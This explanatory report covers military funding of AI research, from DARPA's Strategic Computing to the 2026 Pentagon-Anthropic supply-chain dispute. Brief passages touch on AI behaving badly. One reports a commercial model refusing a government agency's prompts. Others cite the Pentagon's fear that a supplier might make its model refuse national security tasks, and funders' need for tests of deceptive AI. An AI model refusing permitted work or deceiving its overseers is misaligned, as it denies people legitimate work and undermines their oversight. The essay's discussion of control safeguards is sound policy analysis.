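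They trace the programme to four things that happened to coincide. Robert Kahn, who ran Licklider's old office, believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. President Reagan was raising defence spending. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build intelligent computers, which alarmed many in Congress more than the Soviet Union did. Kahn's boss, DARPA director Robert Cooper, could win support for the idea.

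Kahn drew the plan as a pyramid. Infrastructure, such as networks and a service for making experimental chips, formed the base. The layers above it were better microelectronics, faster computer designs, AI software and, at the top, machine intelligence. Kahn wanted to fund the lower layers and see what became possible. Cooper told him that Congress and the armed services would pay only for products, and insisted on a timetable of military applications. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes Cooper's success in Washington to his willingness to name such products, though Kahn thought naming them was something of a fool's errand.

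| Demonstration project | Service | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | A vehicle that finds its own way using machine vision | Ended early; related work continued at Carnegie Mellon |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | An automated assistant for a combat pilot | Ended early, leaving some useful components |
| Battle Management | Navy | Software to help commanders plan operations | Two working systems for planning and analysis |

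The initiative changed how much AI research was done and who did it. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share for applied research rose from 58% to 69%. About 60% of the initiative's funds went to industry. More than 20 of its 30 prime contractors for software and AI were established defence firms.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed "for want of connection". The plan required every layer of the pyramid to advance together, but two crucial parts of the software fell behind. Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, worked on narrow problems, but nobody could combine their abilities in one general-purpose program. Vision researchers could not find a method that reliably turned millions of data points into a coherent picture, so the land vehicle could not do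 what Cooper had promised.

Management made this worse. The historians count at least eight attempts in ten years to impose a scheme on the programme. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whose plan had combined the two men's approaches, all left within months of one another in 1985. Congress's deficit-cutting law then greatly reduced the budget, partly because Reagan exempted his Strategic Defense Initiative and left programmes like this one to absorb more of the cuts. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, saw little promise in expert systems and sharply cut their funding. By the end of the decade DARPA was pursuing very fast computers for scientific problems and had stopped talking about machine intelligence. Spending continued until June 1993 and totalled $1,000,417,775.68, a figure Roland obtained only through a freedom of information request.

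Much of the work DARPA funded through its Strategic Computing Initiative, launched in 1983, outlasted the programme. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their original goals. A chip-making service let students and academics test their own designs, and DARPA kept it going because no company would. The initiative also helped to prove that computers with thousands of processors working at once could be practical, though Thinking Machines, a manufacturer that DARPA had strongly favoured, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of critics, had feared that the programme would produce autonomous weapons, and it failed to do so only because the technology wasn't good enough.

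The Japanese project that had frightened Congress did not overtake the United States either. American software engineering and AI extended their lead over the decade, and some of the initiative's supporters thought Japan had taken the wrong direction from the start. As with the German bomb, people seeking funds could make the most use of a rival's programme before anyone knew how it would turn out.

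### The claim that DART repaid everything

DARPA's defenders often cite the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped military planners schedule the movement of troops and equipment for the 1991 Gulf War. Ted Kral, a manager at the contractor BBN, thought of it during the build-up to the war, and a team produced a prototype in about eight weeks. Hedberg (2002) reports that DART paid back all of DARPA's thirty years of investment in AI within a few months.

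The claim that DART repaid DARPA's investment in AI comes from Victor Reis, the agency's director at the time, and it has changed as people have repeated it. In a 1994 report by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a former director says that DART "justified" the whole investment, which is a weaker claim. Roland and Shiman repeat the repayment claim only as something people say, and only about the AI spending under Strategic Computing.

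DARPA spent about $735 million on AI research from 1984 to 1988 alone, according to the National Research Council's tables, so DART would have had to save more than that to repay the agency's investment in AI. The war cost around $61 billion, and a saving of just over 1% is not absurd. But the prototype reached planners at about the start of 1991, when much of the force had already arrived in Saudi Arabia. Measuring its savings would require an estimate of how planners would have moved the remaining troops and brought everyone home without it. That estimate should allow for ordinary scheduling software, since airlines and freight companies had been working on similar problems for decades. Until someone makes that comparison, the claim is a director's opinion of his own agency. DART was probably very useful, and it may well have covered its own cost many times over.

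### Prizes for robot cars, and the origins of Siri

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should be able to operate without a crew by 2015. DARPA returned to the problem its Autonomous Land Vehicle project had failed to solve, this time by offering a prize. The first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, promised $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got as far as eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize, and in October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, with Stanford's in first place. A third contest in 2007 added traffic and junctions, and was won by Carnegie Mellon, where research on driverless vehicles had continued since the 1980s.

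A prize suited the problem because DARPA could set the task and the test in advance, which it had failed to do for speech research in the 1970s, and leave the method to the teams. The teams also bore much of the cost. Google soon hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and began its own driverless car project in 2009. The Army missed its 2015 target for driverless vehicles, so companies gained more from the contests than did the soldiers for whom Congress wanted the vehicles.

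DARPA's other well-known success of the decade was CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. From 2003, SRI led about 300 researchers in building a program that would learn to manage its user's messages, meetings and tasks. The usual estimate of its cost is about $150 million. SRI set up a company called Siri in 2007 to bring an assistant to mobile phones, Apple bought it in 2010, and the iPhone has included Siri since 2011. The product drew on CALO's people and ideas more than on its finished software, and its speech recognition came from Nuance, another company with roots at SRI. By then, private companies were taking the lead in AI.

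### Whether the money changed the questions

Historians have argued since the 1980s about whether military funding distorted science, beginning with physics. Paul Forman showed in 1987 how completely physicists had come to depend on the armed forces, and Kaiser (2020) summarises the figures in a lecture at MIT. American funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in about fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. Defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, supplied 96% of it in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in between. Forman argued that physicists thought they were choosing their own problems while the money drew them towards devices and techniques with military uses. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) discusses Stuart Leslie's similar argument about MIT and Stanford.

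Two other writers extended the argument to computing. In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards linked the design of Cold War computers to a military vision of a world that commanders could watch and control from one place. Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, thought that sponsors rarely gave researchers orders. In his view, the field's vocabulary was vague enough for researchers and sponsors to each see what they wanted in the same project. The word "planning", for example, could describe both a student's program and a general's job.

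Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, instead describes physics as having flourished and diversified under military patronage, even in fields as remote from military use as particle physics, while physicists gained influence over government. Joan Lisa Bromberg's *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) tests the idea that this patronage distorted physics, using laser physics, the field that supporters of the idea liked to cite. She finds that scientists who built military devices also worked on the foundations of quantum theory, and that for one of them, Marlan Scully, each kind of work helped the other. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, add that patrons could not dictate results. One military-funded study, based on interviews with Soviet refugees, concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular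 than American leaders wanted to believe.

A sponsor can decide which questions scientists study without deciding what they find. The refugee study existed because the armed forces wanted to know about the Soviet Union. It counters the charge that sponsors dictate findings, but Forman did not need to make that charge.

How well each account fits AI depends on the decade. Kevles's fits Licklider's years very well. Licklider, a psychologist, used a command-and-control budget to build the kind of computing he believed in, and McCarthy, Minsky and Newell used the money to study intelligence much as they liked. Forman's account fits better after 1969. Stanford rewrote its proposal, SRI lost robotics money, and by the late 1980s over two-thirds of federal AI funding was for applied work, nearly all of it from the Pentagon. DARPA's yearly tests of speech systems, which began after the failure of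 the 1970s, spread the best techniques quickly but may also have discouraged people from trying different ones. Strategic Computing fits neither account. DARPA asked for three military machines and funded them generously, but no amount of money would have enabled the researchers to deliver two of them, and they often produced something other than what DARPA had requested.

To show that military money distorted AI, one would need to know how AI would have developed without it, and the available comparisons are poor. Britain's research council was a civilian body, but after Lighthill's report it cut its support for AI rather than funding a different, freer kind. Japan's Fifth Generation programme was also civilian, yet it focused on reasoning by explicit rules much as DARPA did, which suggests that both were following what most experts then believed. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a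 review of Roland and Shiman's book, the computer scientist Jonathan Bowen wondered what would have happened if Strategic Computing had backed networking instead of AI. He pointed out that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding. But the web ran on the internet, which DARPA had funded earlier.

The same difficulty applies to the question of human control, which matters most for a Singularity-level risk. Strategic Computing aimed to build machine intelligence, but none of its four official goals concerned keeping it under human control. Good had raised that problem in 1965, when ARPA's AI funding was least restricted, but the researchers who could have taken it up mostly worked on other things. Much later, DARPA funded research on making AI reliable. A civilian funder might have started sooner, but the foundations and companies that supported early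 AI are not known for having done so.

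## What economists have measured about defence research spending

No one can observe how AI would have developed without the Pentagon's money, but economists can estimate what military research funding adds on average. They compare industries, places or firms that received more of it than others for reasons unrelated to how well they would have done anyway. The best-known studies cover technologies from radar to rockets, and none is specifically about AI.

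### Whether public money replaces private money

When a government pays for more research, companies might do less, an effect economists call crowding out. Specialised engineers are scarce in the short run, so a government that wants more of them may bid up their pay and draw them away from private projects. The opposite effect, crowding in, occurs when public research money leads private firms to spend more on research. A military contract might pay for a laboratory that a company also uses for civilian work, or produce knowledge that other firms in the industry can build on.

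*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) estimated which effect is larger, using records of 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and of French firms that did research between 1980 and 2015. A simple comparison would mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing, where companies would have spent more anyway.

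The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much public money an industry gets but has no other link to what its companies spend on research. Their instrument is predicted defence research spending, which they calculate by giving each industry a fixed share of its country's total and letting only the total change. The total rises and falls with wars, elections and terrorist attacks. A build-up like the one after 11 September 2001 brings far more research money to aerospace than to textiles, whatever the commercial prospects of either. If private research then grows unusually fast in aerospace, the public money probably caused it.

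"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that government research funding crowds in private funding. On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%. The 2019 version of the paper put the figure at 4.3%, so the estimate depends somewhat on how it is calculated.

Suppose the government pays for $1 billion of research a year in some industry and companies pay for $1.5 billion. Another $100 million from the government is a 10% increase. Companies would then add 5% to 6% of $1.5 billion, or $75 million to $90 million, so total research would rise by $175 million to $190 million. In the 2019 version, Moretti and colleagues used a similar calculation to estimate that $3.0 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led to $1.6 billion of extra private research, or about 54 cents for each public dollar.

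The same formula gives absurd answers for frontier AI. If companies spent $200 billion and the government $2 billion, the formula would imply that an extra $200 million of public money brings in at least $10 billion of private money. The 5% to 6% figure is an average over many industries from before the current AI boom, and should not be applied to a field where private spending is so much larger than the government's.

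Moretti and colleagues also found that the extra money paid for more research, since the number of research staff rose while wages rose only a little. The effect extended to other countries. When the American government funded more research in its chemical industry, German chemical companies also spent more of their own money on research. Productivity improved slightly. US defence research grew by 52% between 2001 and 2004, and by the 2019 estimate this added 0.006 of a percentage point to yearly productivity growth, without accounting for the taxes or spending cuts needed to fund the research.

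The main weakness is that a military build-up brings orders for aircraft and missiles as well as research contracts, and companies may spend more on research to win those orders. Moretti and colleagues control for each industry's output, which deals with part of this problem, but some of the apparent crowding in may still be a response to expected sales. They also warn that they did not compare defence research with other public research, which might do more good for the same money.

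### The places that received wartime contracts

In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) study a much larger change, the Second World War. They collected the records of all 2,254 contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Vannevar Bush ran. The contracts were worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, up from very few before the war.

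Gross and Sampat grouped patents by county and field, so communications technology in one Massachusetts county, for example, counted as one cluster. They compared clusters that received a lot of wartime research with clusters that received less or none. Up to 1940, patenting followed the same trend in heavily and lightly funded clusters. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones, relative to where they had started.

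Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of MIT and Harvard, is the extreme case. The wartime office set up two large radar laboratories there and funded 45.5% of the county's communications patents from 1941 to 1948. Communications patenting in the county rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to its prewar level when the contracts ended, and by 1965 was more than ten times that level.

The long delay suggests that the contracts did more than pay for inventions. Gross and Sampat found that neither later patents by the wartime contractors nor patents that built directly on wartime inventions could explain the growth. Later federal money helped but was not essential. New firms and inventors seem to have moved to places where others already worked on the same technology, and their arrival attracted more. Counties with a lot of wartime research in a field also had more new firms and more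 jobs in related industries decades later.

Bush's office gave contracts to whoever could deliver good results fastest, so some of the places it funded may have been about to grow quickly anyway. This is less likely because trends were similar before 1940 and the office chose projects for their use in the war rather than their commercial promise.

Migration is a harder problem, because an engineer who moved from Ohio to Massachusetts lowered the patent count in one place and raised it in the other. The 40% to 50% therefore measures a gap between places, not a gain for the country. To look for a national gain, Gross and Sampat compared the United States with other countries and found that American patenting pulled sharply ahead after the war in the technologies the office had funded. European industry's recovery from the war may partly explain this.

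Their most useful result for steering is that American invention as a whole moved permanently towards electronics and communications after the war. Radar had made up 6.6% of the office's patents, compared with 0.2% of all American patents between 1933 and 1940. A large enough military sponsor can therefore influence what a country's inventors work on long after it stops paying them, although it took a world war to produce that much spending.

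### The space race

The space race lets economists test the effects of peacetime spending driven by prestige and rivalry. NASA is a civilian agency, but Congress created it in response to Sputnik, and much of its money went to the kinds of manufacturers that built missiles. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied how NASA's contracts affected American manufacturing.

Kantor and Whalley needed to separate the effect of the money from the strength of the places that received it. According to an interview by the American Economic Association, they used declassified CIA documents to identify which industries in which counties already specialised in technologies relevant to space before the space race began. Those industries received a windfall because of Soviet actions, not because of local changes in places such as Los Angeles. Kantor and Whalley followed manufacturing in Los Angeles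 and elsewhere from 1947 to 1992.

Research by NASA's contractors raised output, employment and investment in space-related industries but had only modest effects on the economy as a whole. Kantor told Florida State University (2026), his employer, that the economic results were "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume". This weakens the case that a "moonshot" for AI safety would pay for itself through general economic growth.

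However, a comparison between counties misses benefits that all counties share equally. If the space programme helped to produce a better computer chip, for example, factories everywhere could buy it. The study also covers only manufacturing, and many of the later benefits of better electronics went to other parts of the economy.

### Defence research and long-run productivity

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, avoid this limitation by studying the American economy as a whole. They went through the research budgets of five agencies, including the Pentagon and NASA, from 1947 to 2019 and found 257 large changes. They read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each one had happened. They dropped 46 changes made in response to the state of the economy, such as stimulus spending in a recession, because the recession itself might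 have affected productivity. Most of the others were made for longer-term reasons, such as closing a missile gap or curing cancer.

The economists then tracked how total factor productivity changed over the next fifteen years. This measures how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital. They dated each change in research spending from when Congress voted the money, because companies often know about new spending years before the government pays it out.

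An increase in non-defence research funding large enough to raise the government's total stock of research by 1% had no visible effect on productivity for several years, but after fifteen years productivity was about 0.2% higher. Some of that gain came from new schools, roads and other public works that followed the research money. After removing this part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140% to 210%.

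A rough calculation shows where such a large number comes from. They estimate that a 1% increase in the stock of non-defence research raises output by about 0.06%. The stock has averaged 3.9% of a year's GDP, so adding 1% to it costs 0.039% of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, so each extra dollar of research adds roughly $1.50 to output every year while the research remains useful.

The results for defence research were quite different. Productivity rose between about two and eight years after an increase in defence research and then fell below its starting path, though the later fall was mostly too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Private research followed a similar course. For each extra dollar in the stock of defence research, the stock of private research was as much as 85 cents higher after about five years, but later as much as 88 cents lower, than it would otherwise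 have been.

Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest two reasons for the difference. The armed forces keep much of their research secret, so other firms cannot easily build on it. They also spend more of their research money on developing particular products. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, while as much as 32 cents of each extra non-defence dollar went to basic research, which tends to have wider uses.

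These findings don't rule out an effect of defence research on productivity. In one version of the estimate, increasing government research by 1% through defence research alone changes productivity by between −0.22% and 0.39%. The range for non-defence research, 0.06% to 0.19%, falls entirely within the range for defence. Fifteen years may also be too short a period to capture the benefits. GPS took longer than that to go from approval to full operation, so most of its civilian benefits would have come too late to count.

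Fieldhouse and Mertens's results for NASA conflict with Kantor and Whalley's. When they looked only at changes in NASA's budget, productivity still rose by about 0.2%, though more slowly. Perhaps the space programme's benefits spread too widely to show up in a comparison of counties. Or perhaps the growth linked to NASA in the national figures had other causes, which are hard to rule out because its budget rose and fell so sharply only once.

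### Why both results can hold

Moretti and colleagues found that defence research draws in private money and raises productivity, while Fieldhouse and Mertens found little lasting benefit. These results conflict less than they seem to, because both teams found that private research rises at first. Moretti and colleagues relate a company's research mainly to what the government spent the year before, so they would find the early rise but could easily miss a fall ten years later.

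If a military build-up draws engineers out of medical devices and into aerospace, aerospace companies may do more research while the country as a whole does not. A comparison of industries would record the gain in aerospace, while a national total would also include the loss elsewhere. Moretti and colleagues found that wages rose only a little, which suggests there were enough research workers to meet the added demand, but they did not study specialists as scarce as today's leading AI researchers.

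Finally, the productivity gain that Moretti and colleagues report is small, at an extra 0.006 of a percentage point a year. That would be almost impossible to detect in figures for the whole American economy, which move by far more than that. Even if defence research had exactly the effect they estimate, Fieldhouse and Mertens would probably still report an inconclusive result.

Economists mainly disagree about whether crowding in lasts. If private research eventually falls by as much as it rose, defence money mostly changes when companies do their research and perhaps what they work on. A temporary rise would still be useful to an official worried about a danger that may be only a few years away, but it would be a poor basis for a field that needs decades of steady work.

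### Letting firms choose the project

How a defence ministry awards money may matter as much as how much it spends. The Pentagon usually tells companies exactly what it wants. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives the example of an Air Force call for a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". Few companies outside the defence business would notice such a request. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the American defence sector has become less innovative than the rest of the economy since the early 1990s, when mergers left fewer, larger contractors.

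In 2018 the Air Force began holding open competitions alongside the usual calls in its Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives research contracts to small firms. In the open competitions, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the open competitions with the usual calls in *Opening up Military Innovation*.

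Economists used a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose judges score every application and fund those with at least 70 points. A firm with 71 points is probably about as good as a firm with 69, but only one of them gets the money. If the firms just above the line later do much better than the firms just below it, the award is probably the reason. Comparing all winners with all losers would be less reliable, because the judges presumably picked better firms.

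Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital, obtain patents and win later defence contracts outside the small-business programme. Those later contracts suggest that the armed forces adopted the technology. Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it did make a firm more likely to win further small-business contracts, so the programme seems to have been supporting firms that had become good at applying to it.

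According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2021), open competitions also attracted firms that were on average almost ten years younger than other applicants, about half the size, and less likely to have worked for the Pentagon before. The Air Force awarded more than 2,200 open contracts in about two years.

Letting firms decide what to build seems to help in itself, not only by attracting better firms to open competitions. In the 2021 version of their paper, Howell and colleagues found that awards also had a positive effect in conventional competitions whose topics were less specific.

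The method works best for firms near the cut-off and is less informative about the strongest applicants, who would have won easily. The evidence also comes from one service and a short period, because the data in Howell and colleagues' 2022 version end in 2019, which leaves at most two years of open competitions. A patent or a venture capital investment is a sign that a firm has something to sell, but the public does not necessarily benefit.

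Officials who fund research on keeping advanced AI under control have good reason to ask for ideas instead of specifying a product if they cannot yet describe a good test for a deceptive AI system. But a completely open call would probably bring in many more proposals for useful AI agents than for ways to stop them, because agents have more customers. It would make more sense to specify the problem and leave the method open, as DARPA did with its desert race for driverless vehicles. The result for less specific conventional topics suggests that this could keep some of the benefits of openness.

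DARPA usually relies on its programme managers more than on competitions. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues name the managers' authority and the agency's administrative flexibility as the key elements of this "ARPA model". They think it suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies where existing institutions are failing to develop promising ideas. Technologies often improve slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off, and the model suits those near the start of that curve.

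Research on controlling AI far more capable than today's fits this description fairly well, because it has a clear purpose but no settled methods, and companies in a race have reasons to underinvest in it. Still, Azoulay and colleagues explain how the DARPA model works and where it belongs, but don't estimate how much more it achieves than ordinary grants. Other parts of the US government have copied the model, but nobody has randomly assigned similar projects to a DARPA-style director or a conventional committee. DARPA's fame rests largely on a few well-known successes such as the ARPANET.

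### What carries over to work on AI risk

An official could reasonably expect from these studies that defence money will influence private research, but not that it will steer that research towards safety. Companies follow what the military is buying, and most of the money the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomy in 2027 is for drones and computing. If crowding in works for AI at all, a large order for autonomous weapons would encourage companies to spend more of their own money on autonomy.

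If American spending on more powerful AI leads foreign companies to do more of the same research, it may shrink the lead that, in the race model, gives a country time for precautions. Moretti and colleagues studied only OECD countries, so their results don't show how large this effect would be in China, where it matters most. The same effect would be welcome for safety research, which is a reason to publish that research where possible, especially if secrecy is why other defence research has had so few wider benefits.

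The economists counted patents, contracts, jobs, private research and output. None of them measured protection against rare catastrophes, and preventing a disaster would not show up in what they counted. The same problem affects ordinary defence research. Fieldhouse and Mertens's figures leave out the value of deterring a war, which was the point of much of the spending, and the patents that Gross and Sampat counted were a by-product of an effort to defeat Germany and Japan. The economic return, whether high or low, is therefore a weak basis for deciding whether to pay for safety research. Jones's test for whether to spend anything depends on how much of the risk the research would remove, which these studies do not help to estimate.

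Their methods could still be useful on a smaller scale. A funder that scored proposals for AI safety research could spend several years following the applicants just above and below the cut-off, and check whose tests and monitoring tools AI companies had adopted. That would show whether the grants produced tests and tools that people use, but not whether these would work on a system more intelligent than its makers.

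## How military contracts now affect the leading AI companies

In the 1960s, a few universities depended on Licklider's office for their computers. Today's leading AI companies get their money from investors and paying users, and the Pentagon is one customer among many, mostly buying access to models they have already trained. It can ask for a different product or go elsewhere, but it has little say in what a company studies. However, it also has legal powers that ordinary customers lack, and it used them against a supplier in 2026.

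### From Project Maven to the 2025 awards

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of its employees signed a protest letter, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Other contractors took over the work, and the Pentagon still requests funding for the project's successor, the Maven Smart System.

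The companies later relaxed their rules. OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. These changes all came before the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, so the awards cannot have caused them, though the hope of military business may have.

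Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, according to CDAO (2025), the announcement by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, but the department may spend much less. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year. That was about 2% of the company's revenue, which was running at more than $5 billion a year by August 2025. The same sum would have been about 1% of OpenAI's revenue at the time and 0.03% of that of Alphabet, Google's parent. Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the ceiling, by listing on the stock market in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

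### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Most of what the public knows about these contracts comes from a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out a history that both sides largely accept. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. By January 2026, Claude Gov's rules allowed some uses that Anthropic restricts for commercial users, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The rules had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance with those limits in place.

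In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every limit on Claude's use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

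For the Pentagon, the main issue was who decides how the military uses AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. In his January AI strategy, he had already ordered that every AI contract permit any lawful use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time to request an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, commanders had good reason to object, since they might need an answer during an attack. Voters can also remove a president who misuses AI, but not a company's chief executive.

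Michael has described Anthropic's limits more broadly than the court record does. In a CNBC interview that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces in part, he said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The undisputed facts in the California case include only the two prohibitions that Anthropic refused to give up.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were contradictory, since one implied that the company endangered national security and the other that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military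 contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Michael and Amodei were still negotiating the contract, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the Pentagon's letter, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close".

The government's lawyers later described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists their statements in the California case, including one that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. CNBC, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, reported that Anthropic's models continued to support American military operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

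### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once a model is in use the company cannot change it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully, as MeriTalk reports.

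On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not question the company's motives, because it thought the law concerned what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

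On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could be used against any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government opposed the petition, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court takes the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the Pentagon, but other agencies can still use Claude.

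The majority's reasoning could extend beyond surveillance and weapons to safeguards against loss of control. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse any order to switch off its own monitoring. The supplier would then have built in a restriction that the customer could not remove. The Pentagon has not objected to such safeguards, and a court might treat them differently, but a cautious supplier now has a reason to ask before adding one.

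### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI (2026) said it wanted the people defending the United States to have the best tools, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It set three "red lines" barring the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

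The contract nonetheless permits "all lawful purposes", subject to existing safety and oversight rules. To enforce its red lines, OpenAI relies partly on keeping the models in the cloud, rather than on devices such as drones, and running its own software to check how people use them. Amodei called this safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the contract. After public criticism, OpenAI also amended the contract to require a separate agreement for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*.

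On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department wants several suppliers so that it does not depend on one. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a July letter to Hegseth that the department had published almost nothing about the terms, and asked for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked why the list included Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies kept limits like OpenAI's.

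Use of GenAI.mil for everyday work grew quickly. The platform had 80,000 users when it launched with Google's Gemini in December 2025, and 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini around the start of September, and the platform is open to about 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Later that month came the highest count yet, more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

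Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, which is doubtful, because six weeks earlier the department counted only 1.3 million people who had ever used the platform. Those people had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. Even 99 million prompts would average only 76 per person, or about one every two days, so many of them had probably just tried it out.

### Whether contracts change what companies build

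The clearest effect of military contracts is that AI companies make special versions of existing products. Anthropic made Claude Gov for national security users, and ChatGPT and Grok have special versions for GenAI.mil. A government customer might want its own version because the commercial one can refuse its prompts. This happened to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 when it was using the commercial Claude, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

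There is little sign that the contracts have changed the underlying models or the direction of research. A maximum of $100 million a year is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions that the largest technology companies are spending on buildings and equipment. Anthropic has also influenced the government. In April 2026, a month after suing the government, it announced Mythos, a model the government had not asked it to build. Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that officials began discussing how to work with the company on it. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency was already using it.

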